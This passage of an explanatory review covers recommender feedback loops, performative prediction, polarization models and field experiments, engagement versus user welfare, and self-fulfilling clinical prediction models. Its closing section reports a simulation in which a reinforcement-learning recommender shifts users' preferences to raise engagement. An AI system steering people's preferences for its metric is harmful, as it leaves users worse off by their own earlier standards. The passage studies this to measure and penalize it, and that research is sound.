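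The calming effect of neutral videos depends on the watching formula's doubtful assumption that everybody watches half of any neutral video, however extreme their views. Under this assumption, someone who starts at +1 and sees only neutral videos ends up at 0.18. Real partisans might swipe such videos away after two seconds. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that the formula handles neutral content badly, but their concern is that even perfectly neutral people watch only half of it.

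A loop can also hold a consensus in place. In one run, a video with a stance of 0.1 went viral, and opinions gathered between 0.1 and 0.2. The population became less polarized, but the recommender still determined where opinions settled.

### When creators follow their audience

People in these two models move toward whatever they see. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses biased assimilation, the rule from Dean and Morgenstern's model, so content that people dislike pushes them away. Creators also adapt, making their content more like the tastes of users who enjoy it and less like the tastes of users who don't.

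Lin and colleagues prove that such a system eventually polarizes from almost any starting point. Everyone ends up as close as you like to a single point, or to one of two exactly opposite points, no matter how many features describe their tastes. The theorem has these conditions:

- Every creator always has at least some minimum chance of being shown to every user.
- Any content a user likes or dislikes moves them by at least some minimum amount.
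- Neither side changes too fast, and creators change more slowly than users.

The proof shows that from almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations would lead to one or two camps. Since every recommendation has a positive chance of occurring, so does the whole sequence, and given unlimited time it will occur. Once formed, the camps never dissolve, because members like everything from their own camp and dislike everything from the other, and both reactions keep them where they are. Nothing pulls them back to an original opinion, so this entrenchment is more lasting than that in Rossi and colleagues' model.

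This argument doesn't establish how long polarization takes, which Lin and colleagues leave as an open question. With 100 users and 50 equally likely creators, any particular set of recommendations for a single step has a chance of about one in 10¹⁷⁰, so the proof alone would allow waiting times far longer than the age of the universe. But in their simulations with 100 users, 50 creators and ten features, nearly all runs approached polarization within 1,000 steps, even though the simulated users didn't meet the condition on minimum movement.

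Random recommendations polarized the system fastest. They keep showing people content they dislike, which drives them away from it, and they give all creators similar audiences, which moves the creators in similar directions. So polarization in this model requires neither personalization nor retraining. The theorem is mainly about how users and creators react to each other, and it offers little evidence that learning from feedback causes polarization.

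Showing each user only the closest creator prevented the split. On a scale where 1 means complete polarization, the creators then scored 0.27, about what randomly scattered creators would score. But each user saw only one kind of content, and the system created many tiny camps instead of two large ones.

### Adding friends

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, January 2026) adds a social network among users. Each user's opinion depends on their friends, their original opinion and the creator they are watching, and creators respond to their audiences.

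They first prove that without friends, if creators never change and the recommender always picks the creator closest to the user, each user stays with one creator for good and moves steadily closer to that creator's position. The recommendation therefore becomes more accurate the longer it lasts. They also prove that when users stick with fixed creators, opinions settle, and that friends and recommended content compete for influence over where they settle. This competition is partly built into the model, because the weights on the two have to add up to 1.

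One proposed recommender looks for content near the average opinion of everyone within a certain number of links of the user. In a simulation of 600 users and 50 creators, with friendships mostly between like-minded people, matching users to the closest content produced clusters around creators, and these clusters sharpened over time. Averaging over people up to three links away largely removed the clusters while keeping satisfaction high, but averaging over six links reduced satisfaction much more. Another test of the recommender used a network of 4,039 Facebook users with real friendships but simulated opinions.

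Satisfaction here means how close the content is to the user's current opinion. Under this definition, any departure from the closest match makes users worse off, so it doesn't allow for users who enjoy variety.

| Model | Effect of opposing content | Pull toward original opinion | Where opinions end up | What reduces the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Attracts | Yes | One of two positions, depending on early chance | More random recommendations |
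| Davidson and Ye | Attracts, but people watch little of it | Yes, but weak | Near the extremes if all content is extreme | Popular neutral content |
| Lin and colleagues | Repels | No | Consensus or two opposite camps | Showing users only the closest creators |
| Schüepp and colleagues | Attracts | Yes | Clusters around creators | Content near the average of the user's network |

A more random feed makes opinions milder in the first row's model but polarizes people in the third row's. Whether to add randomness therefore depends largely on whether opposing content attracts people or repels them.

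### Experiments on real feeds

Large field experiments on this question have had conflicting results. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, cite attempts to reduce polarization by changing people's feeds, for example by showing them more content from the other party. Polarization fell in one study and rose in another. Polarization here often means *affective polarization*, which is hostility toward the opposing party rather than disagreement about policy.

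The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between Meta and outside academics that published its first results in 2023. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers showed some of these users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered attitude measures, including affective polarization and ideological extremity.

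*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes a more drastic change, in which some users saw posts in reverse chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change over the three months. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts, also found no detectable change in attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Garcia (2023) concluded in a *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, that the studies show the limits of trying to depolarize people by changing feed algorithms.

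These results are hard to reconcile with the fast-adjusting reader in Rossi and colleagues' model, whose opinion would have nearly settled after twenty articles. They are easier to reconcile with a model in which opinions respond slowly, or one in which friends influence opinions more than the feed does.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments from 2021 to 2024 with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants spent an average of about 23 minutes watching up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a copy of YouTube's interface. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. A balanced algorithm offered two from each side, and a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video.

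The slanted algorithm changed what people watched but hardly changed their policy views. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals' choices and fell by 12 among conservatives'. On an index of policy views from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The only statistically significant shifts in policy views were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same minimum-wage study.

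A recommender learns from clicks, not opinions. If it counted raw clicks from this experiment, it would overestimate how much people wanted slanted videos, because participants mostly picked from what was on offer. They chose their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than random choice would produce. In the reader model, a preference of that size corresponds to an opinion of only about 0.1, though their real preference may be stronger, since they could only partly tell a video's politics from its thumbnail. Still, a slanted feed could produce clicks that appear to support the slant while viewers' beliefs stayed the same.

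The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, in which recommendations become more and more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and again the sequence had no substantial effect on their attitudes. The researchers had to build the escalating sequences themselves because, in the recommendations they had collected from YouTube, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. They also cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased how much balanced news people watched but did not detectably change their attitudes.

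### Hostility had an effect where slant did not

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the clearest effect of a feed on political feelings. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds on X. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving these posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

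Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to roughly three years of rising partisan animosity in the United States. The intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, too early to show whether the changes lasted.

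Most models of polarization describe content only by which side it is on. In one experiment, cutting content from like-minded sources by a third had no measurable effect over three months, while hiding most hostile posts in another experiment had a measurable effect within a week. The experiments also differed in other ways, including platform and year, but one plausible reading is that what a post expresses about opponents matters more than which side it comes from. If so, these models may be using the wrong feature.

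The experiment is also relevant to whether retraining would correct a hostile feed. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Political posts in general did get more engagement than other posts, so Piccardi and colleagues think that ranking by engagement probably already amplifies hostile ones. But in a feed already full of politics, training on engagement would do little to make a recommender show more or fewer hostile posts. The experiment shows that hostile content affects feelings, but it didn't test what a recommender would learn from the affected users, so it can't show that a feedback loop keeps those feelings in place.

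### Is three months too short?

Someone who believes that feeds have polarized people over many years can reasonably reply that a few weeks or months of a different feed wouldn't undo it. Suppose that opinions approach their new resting point exponentially, with a time constant of three years. After three months, only 8% of the final change has happened. A three-month experiment that can detect changes no smaller than 2 points on the 100-point scale would then miss any long-run effect smaller than 25 points, and 25 points would be an enormous effect.

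The same assumption fits badly with the experiment on hostile posts. With a time constant of three years, seven days would produce only 0.6% of the final change, so a shift of 2.11 points in a week would imply a final shift of about 330 points on a 100-point scale. Feelings toward the other party must therefore respond much faster, at least at first, and three months should be long enough to detect the response. Beliefs about policy might still move slowly, but anyone making this reply would then have to specify which attitudes are slow, and slow change couldn't explain every null result.

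A stronger version of the reply is that the experiments changed only individual feeds. Participants' friends, favourite commentators and politicians were still responding to the usual algorithms. Suppose a person's opinion is 80% the average opinion of their friends and 20% their feed. Moving one person's feed by 1 point then moves their opinion by 0.2 points, but moving everybody's feed by 1 point eventually moves everybody's opinion by a full point, because their friends' opinions change too. In this example, an experiment on scattered individuals would detect only a fifth of the effect of changing the whole platform, however long the experiment lasted.

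The shift may also be complete and persist without the feed, as in Lin and colleagues' model, where the camps never dissolve. That would explain why removing a slanted feed doesn't change attitudes, but removing a feed that never influenced anyone would produce the same null result. If a change in attitudes counts as proof that feeds polarize people, and no change counts as proof that they already have, then no experiment could count against the claim.

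To be testable, the claim has to predict something different from no effect. For example, people who haven't formed a firm view should be easier to move than committed partisans. The YouTube experiments hint at this. Moderates' policy views depended on which video they saw first, and this effect was two or three times as large as the smallest effect of the algorithm that the studies could detect. But committed liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, so the experiments can't show whether they would have moved less.

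Changing users' feeds can help distinguish slow adjustment from completed entrenchment. If opinions are merely slow to change, adding a slanted feed and removing one should have small effects of similar size, which grow the longer the change lasts. If the shift is complete and sustains itself, adding a slanted feed should shift newcomers' opinions, but removing it should leave long-time users' opinions where they are. An experiment on X switched the feed algorithm on for some users and off for others, which made it possible to look for this asymmetry.

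## How badly can a stable system do by its own measure?

A stable feed can be bad for its operator as well as its readers. In Rossi and colleagues' model, one stable feed got clicks on 59% of its articles, while the opposite feed would have got clicks on 81.5%. The maximum shortfall depends on how strongly people respond to the system and what the operator is trying to minimize.

### Learning and steering

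The operator's measure is the performative risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split into a learning term and a steering term. Suppose a company has deployed model φ and is thinking of replacing it with θ. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning lowers the first term, which is the new model's loss on the data the company already has. The term in brackets is the change in the new model's loss once people have reacted to it, and steering makes this change negative. The equation holds by cancellation. If φ is stable, no other model has a lower first term, so any model that beats φ must do so entirely by steering.

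The distinction goes back to *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), which defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that its available actions could cause. For a given loss function, the gain from steering is at most a constant times this power. In the paper's theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power and personalization increases it, while two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services have none.

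### How far away the best model can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. As in the convergence theorem, the loss is γ-strongly convex and the data are ε-sensitive. The bound also requires that moving a data point by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. Every stable model θₛ and every optimal model θₒ then satisfy

‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

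Let d be the distance between the stable model and the optimal one. On the data from the stable model, switching to the optimal model raises the loss by at least γd²/2, because of strong convexity. Steering shifts the data by at most εd, so it can lower the loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model can't be worse overall, so γd²/2 is at most Lεd, and d is therefore at most 2Lε/γ. The optimal model can't be very far away because the increase in loss grows with the square of the distance, while the reduction from steering grows only in proportion to it. The same comparison implies that the stable model's risk exceeds the optimum by at most L²ε²/(2γ).

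The bound on distance is informative when it is small compared with the range of possible models. In the coin example, γ = 2 and ε = 0.2. If θ stays between 0 and ½, so that every prediction is a valid probability, L is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The stable model is at 0.25, so the optimum must lie between 0.05 and 0.45, which excludes only a fifth of the range. The actual distance between the two is 0.083. The bound on risk is more useful here. It guarantees that the stable model's risk is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, and the actual difference is 0.004. If people responded a tenth as strongly, with ε = 0.02, the bound on distance would shrink to 0.02, and the two models would be about 0.004 apart.

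### A stable model that is the worst one available

A weak response doesn't help much if L is large. John Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic give an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* where retraining meets all the conditions of the convergence theorem but converges to the worst model. The loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, and deploying θ always produces the data point z = εθ. Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10.

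For example, suppose θ is how strongly a video service promotes cooking, with negative values meaning it promotes football instead, and z is how much viewers prefer cooking to football. The service earns θz from viewing and spends θ²/2 on promotion, so its profit, θz − θ²/2, is the negative of the loss. Promotion moves viewers' taste in the same direction, to three quarters of the promotion's strength.

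Retraining treats the current taste as fixed. The most profitable promotion for a fixed taste z is θ = z, so each round multiplies θ by 0.75.

| Round | Promotion θ | Resulting taste | Actual profit | Profit the next model would earn on current data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.50 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| 1 | 7.50 | 5.63 | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 5.63 | 4.22 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 3.16 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
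| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the current data, each new model would earn 12.5% more profit than the one it replaces. Once viewers' taste has shifted in response to the weaker promotion, it earns about 44% less. The performative risk is −0.25θ², so the stable model at θ = 0 has a risk of 0, the highest of any model. The lowest risk is −25, at either end of the range, and the gap between the two grows without limit as the range widens.

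The closeness bound still holds here. Moving the taste by one unit can change the loss by up to 10, so L = 10 and the bound is 15. That makes the bound useless, because no model is more than 10 away from the stable one.

A guarantee that retraining will converge does not guarantee a good model. The result depends on ε, the strength of the response. If ε is below ½, zero is the best model and retraining converges to it. If ε is between ½ and 1, retraining still converges to zero, which is now the worst model. If ε is above 1, the convergence theorem no longer applies, and retraining from any starting point except zero goes to one end of the range, where profit is highest.

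Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic constructed this example to show what is possible, so it isn't evidence of how often such cases occur. The size of the gap also depends on the objective. When a model predicts the probability of a click, its squared error lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1. The gap can be larger for revenue or watch time, which vary over a wider range.

### Dropping an action that was paying off

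Mandal and colleagues give a one-state example of a smaller loss of the same kind for a policy. In it, playing action a makes action b more rewarding. For instance, a could be a demanding documentary and b a light comedy that viewers enjoy more when they have had some variety.

Let ε = 0.2. A learner that plays action a 25% of the time earns 0.45 per step from a and 0.55 from b, for an average of 0.525. Because b has the higher reward in this data, retraining makes the learner always play b, with a predicted reward of 0.55. But under this stable policy, b yields only 0.5 per step, almost 5% less than the learner's average before retraining.

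A stable system's shortfall is a loss for the operator, but not necessarily for users. In the promotion example, the optimal models move viewers' taste furthest, to 7.5 in either direction, while the stable model leaves it at zero. Closing the gap may therefore mean steering people more. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a platform that recommends addictive content to drive up engagement. The documentary example is more benign, because the operator there profits by adding some variety. Performative risk can improve in either case, so a better score doesn't show whether users gain.

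### What current data can show

The coin example shows why a company can use current data to check whether its model is stable, but not whether it is optimal. In this table, each row is a deployed model, and each column is a model the company evaluates on the resulting data.

| Deployed model | Loss of θ = 0 | Loss of θ = 0.25 | Loss of θ = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2125 | 0.2278 |
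| θ = 0.25 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| θ = 0.333 | 0.2500 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

The company can check that 0.25 is stable from the middle row alone, where 0.25 has the lowest loss. To find the optimal model, it has to compare the diagonal entries (0.2500, 0.1875 and 0.1833), each of which comes from a different deployment. Without those deployments, the company has to estimate how the data would change, which *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) describes as counterfactual extrapolation.

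*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses a *stability gap* to measure how far a model is from being stable. For a single model, the gap is its loss on its own data minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that data. A gap of zero means the model is stable, but a model with a smaller gap can still be worse. In the coin example, the model at 0.2 has a gap of 0.0016 and a risk of 0.1940, while the optimal model has a larger gap, 0.0044, and a lower risk, 0.1833. In the promotion example, the two best models have the largest gaps.

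Even checking for stability requires suitable data. A service that always plays comedies has no current data on how documentaries would do, so it can't confirm that comedies are the better choice without trying something else or making an assumption. Mandal and colleagues assume that the data cover the alternatives well enough when they extend their convergence result to learning from samples. Data that come only from existing users pose a further problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

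If the company knows an upper limit on how strongly people respond, it can use current data to rule out some models. For each candidate, it takes the loss on current data and subtracts the most that steering could reduce that loss, which is Lε times the candidate's distance from the deployed model. If the result is higher than the deployed model's risk, the candidate can't be an improvement. In the coin example, this rules out every model more than 0.2 away from the stable one, as the closeness bound does. But data from a single deployment contain no information about ε, so the limit has to come from experiments or an assumption.

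### Searching for the optimum

Companies do run such experiments. Hardt and colleagues list A/B tests, which give different versions of a system to randomly chosen users, as one way to account for people's reactions. But an A/B test only captures reactions that happen while it is running. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that drivers may react to a new navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new lending model.

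Small experiments around the current model are enough to find the optimum if the performative risk is convex, meaning that its graph has a single valley. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proves that the risk is convex when the data respond to the model in a suitably regular way and ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for convergence. The coin example meets these conditions.

Finding the optimum is harder without convexity. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, notes that bandit methods can still find it, but they may have to explore the whole range of models, which is often not feasible. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) presents a less demanding method that compares nearby deployments without a model of how people respond. The method provably reaches a stationary point, where the slope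 of the performative risk is close to zero. The stable model in the promotion example is also such a point, even though it is the worst model, so this guarantee alone doesn't rule out a bad result.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm changes the current policy slightly in random directions and measures the reward each variant earns in the environment that variant produces. It then moves the policy a small step toward the variants that earned more. In the documentary example, raising the share of documentaries from 4% to 6% would raise the average reward from 0.507 to 0.511, so the algorithm would keep adding documentaries until their share was near a quarter. Retraining moves the share in the opposite direction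 because it compares the two actions in an environment it treats as fixed.

The guarantee requires that the policy visit every state often enough. It also requires a bonus for varied choices large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The policy is then optimal for the reward with the bonus included. Halving the permitted error takes roughly 16 times as many evaluations, which is a practical obstacle. Chen and Huang's algorithm did better than repeated retraining in a simulation, where evaluations are easy to run. On a real platform, each evaluation would mean deploying a variant and waiting for users to react. Mandal cites a second algorithm from 2025, by Basu and colleagues, that also reaches optimal policies under regularity conditions.

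Kehrenberg and colleagues write that deployers usually want the optimal model, but they give two reasons to prefer a stable one: stability is easier to certify, and the main methods for reaching it require only retraining. Both reasons are about convenience and don't imply that a stable model performs well. A company that chose the optimal model would have to change its routine, because ordinary retraining would undo the choice. In the coin example, one round of retraining moves the optimal model from 0.333 to 0.267, and further rounds bring it back to 0.25.

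## Does a stable system leave its users better off?

The previous section covered the operator's shortfalls, but users can do badly even when the operator's figures are excellent. This can happen for two reasons. First, what the system measures, such as clicks or watch time, may not match what is good for people now. Second, the system may have changed people, so that what suits them now differs from what would have suited them without it. Either can happen without the other. For example, someone who has always loved cooking videos may watch more of them than they would like, while someone who loves them only because a recommender kept showing them may be content.

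### Watching more than you want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a social media platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest hoped someone would take it away. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but it can fail them because it assumes that people want whatever they choose.

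Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. An item appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. After each item, the considered side remains interested with probability q. Items are worth v to it on average while it is interested, and nothing afterwards. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as the user's actual preferences.

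A session therefore has two parts. The considered side enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average, gaining v − W from each. The impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, and each of these costs W. Adding the parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If welfare would be negative, the considered side foresees this and the user never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the formulas give:

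| Moreishness p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform can double session length by adjusting moreishness, but doing so removes the entire benefit to the user. The paper proves that whenever only moreishness (p) changes, sessions are longest exactly where the user's welfare reaches zero. Any further increase in p makes the user quit abruptly, which may be why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

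The session lengths don't reveal the problem, because sessions of 19 items could also come from content that has no moreishness but holds the considered side's interest for longer (q of about 0.947). Welfare would then be 19 instead of 1.

Closing the gap between stable and optimal models wouldn't help users either. The mix with p = 0.909 is already performatively optimal for session length, since the calculation includes how users react to each mix, but it has no value to them.

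Moreishness can go with higher welfare if gripping videos also tend to be better. Suppose v = 2 + 0.4p. Welfare then rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, and engagement is a good guide to welfare over that range. Above p = 0.5, sessions keep getting longer but welfare falls, reaching zero at p = 0.93, when sessions are about 24 items long.

Welfare never becomes negative in this model because users correctly foresee how long they will stay. A user who underestimated the pull of the content would keep coming back even though each session left them worse off, by 9 when v = 2 and p = 0.95. The model also assumes that the considered side is right, which is plausible for someone who regrets losing an evening to their phone but less so for someone who feels guilty about any fun.

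### What users say they want

Researchers can look for this gap by asking people about individual posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each participant, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

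Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For politics, then, an algorithm that increased time on the platform selected tweets that people said they valued less.

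The selected tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Readers felt angrier and worse about the other side after reading them, but also slightly happier.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The resulting feed contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect measure of welfare, since a partisan can sincerely want a feed without opponents in it and be no better off with one.

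The audit was a snapshot of people who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They had already been using the platform, and because people tend to follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them, the algorithm had partly shaped their chronological feeds too. Their answers help measure the gap between engagement and present preferences, but they can't show whether those preferences have changed, which matters for entrenchment.

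A newer study suggests how retraining could maintain such a gap. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or concern for nature, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. People mostly followed accounts whose posts matched their own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15. It was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), for whom it was slightly positive in a replication.

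Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not, presumably because people often reply to argue. According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with posts they dislike would therefore see more of them and argue more. Retraining could stabilize at this point with every prediction correct, since the user would keep replying as the model predicts.

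Epstein and colleagues propose this loop as an explanation but didn't test it causally. They also have little evidence on individual engagement, only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few of these were replies.

### Accurate predictions and worse outcomes

A hospital's records, unlike a social media platform's, include the outcome that matters most, but a model can predict survival well and still reduce it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, but they are the ones who benefited from it, because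 fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 80% survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast group, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, and now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

The table reports the model's performance as the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

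| Stage | Predicted survival, fast group | Actual survival, fast group | Deaths among all 200 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 50% | 50% | 70 | 0.66 |
| After deployment | 50% | 30% | 90 | 0.75 |
| After retraining | 30% | 30% | 90 | 0.75 |

Deploying the model causes twenty more deaths, and its AUC goes up. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the patients it predicted would do badly now do worse. In numerical experiments with other values, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that models can be harmful in this way without extreme treatment effects.

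The middle row does contain a warning, because the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survive. The paper proves that, in its setting, a model whose predictions matched the historical outcomes will also match the outcomes after deployment only if treatment decisions stay the same or change only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect, so a model that matches both has not changed anyone's survival.

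Retraining removes this warning. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) explain in the preprint of the same paper that their setting is a special case of performative prediction, with a single deployment and no update. If we add an update to the example, the new model predicts 30% for the fast group. The hospital makes the same treatment decisions as before, 30% of the group survive, and the model is performatively stable. Someone who checked only the retrained model against recent records would find it perfectly calibrated, with a better AUC than the original.

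The example becomes worse with a cutoff of 40%, because there are then two stable models. A hospital whose first model predicts 50% survival for the fast group keeps treating these patients, and 50% survive. A hospital whose first model predicts 35% stops treating them, and 30% survive. Retraining preserves both policies. Survival is easier to predict when its probability is 30% than when it is 50%, so the harmful model has the lower performative risk (0.185 versus 0.205, measured by squared error) and is performatively optimal.

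A model's AUC can likewise fall because the model helped patients. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors use a model to find the high-risk patients and give them a drug that cuts heart attacks in that group to 15. The total falls from 40 to 25, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

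Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the conditions under which a change in AUC indicates benefit or harm. To apply them, we need to know whether the predicted outcome is desirable and whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. The list applies only to the paper's simple setting, in which patients fall into two groups and the earlier policy was the same for both.

The harm can also grow while the policy stays fixed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, and the model puts some stem-cell transplant recipients below that cutoff. Improvements in ECMO might later make it worthwhile for them, but nobody would find out because none of them receive it.

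*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some self-fulfilling predictions change how an outcome comes about without making it worse. For example, a patient may die after doctors withdraw treatment but would have died anyway. The records look the same when treatment would have saved the patient, so doctors can't learn from them which patients they could have saved.

A hospital can count deaths before and after it deploys a model, though other changes made at the same time may also affect the count. A platform that records only engagement has no comparable measure of whether its users are better off.

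### Judging by earlier and later tastes

Radiotherapy doesn't change whether patients want to live, so we can use the same standard before and after. A recommender can change the standard itself. In the two-video example, we can score both videos by the taste the user started with and by the tastes that two different recommenders would have given them:

| Taste used to judge | Score for cooking | Score for football |
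|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After 20 cooking videos | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| After 20 football videos | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Each recommender produces a user who agrees with its choice. A survey of satisfied users would therefore support whichever recommender the company deployed, even if the survey asked about considered preferences and everyone answered honestly.

Carroll and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to whole recommenders in their 2022 simulation, where reinforcement learning moved users' preferences to a single spot. They represent preferences and items as directions on a circle, and engagement is higher the closer an item's direction is to the user's. All users start near 130 degrees and tend to adopt preferences they expect their future feed to satisfy. Users near 80 degrees, and especially those near 270, choose more consistently than others, so a recommender can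 get more engagement from them.

The simulation scores the items users chose against three sets of preferences. The first is the preferences users had at the time, which the recommender had helped induce. The second is their initial preferences. The third is the preferences they would have had with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. The last two are *baseline preferences*, against which we can measure an induced shift.

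They also trained recommenders with a penalty on shifts, by rewarding them for the sum of all three scores instead of engagement alone.

| Recommender | Score by induced preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

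A company that looked only at engagement would choose reinforcement learning without a penalty, which scores highest in the first column and lowest in the other two. Under this method, users moved toward 270 degrees. An item at 270 degrees perfectly matches a user who is also there, but it scores −0.77 for a user still at 130 degrees. Judged by their initial preferences, users would have been about as happy with no recommendations.

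The penalty reduced engagement under reinforcement learning by about 30% and raised the score based on users' initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. This improvement is unsurprising because the training rewarded it directly. The resulting policy also suits users' initial preferences better than their current ones, which might annoy users whose tastes changed for good reasons.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward changing users' preferences, so the scores don't indicate how much real recommenders change them. A real company would also have to estimate both baselines, because its logs contain neither. When the researchers estimated users' preferences from simulated behaviour, the unpenalized policy scored 1.28 by initial preferences instead of −0.08. The penalized policy still scored higher, at 5.57.

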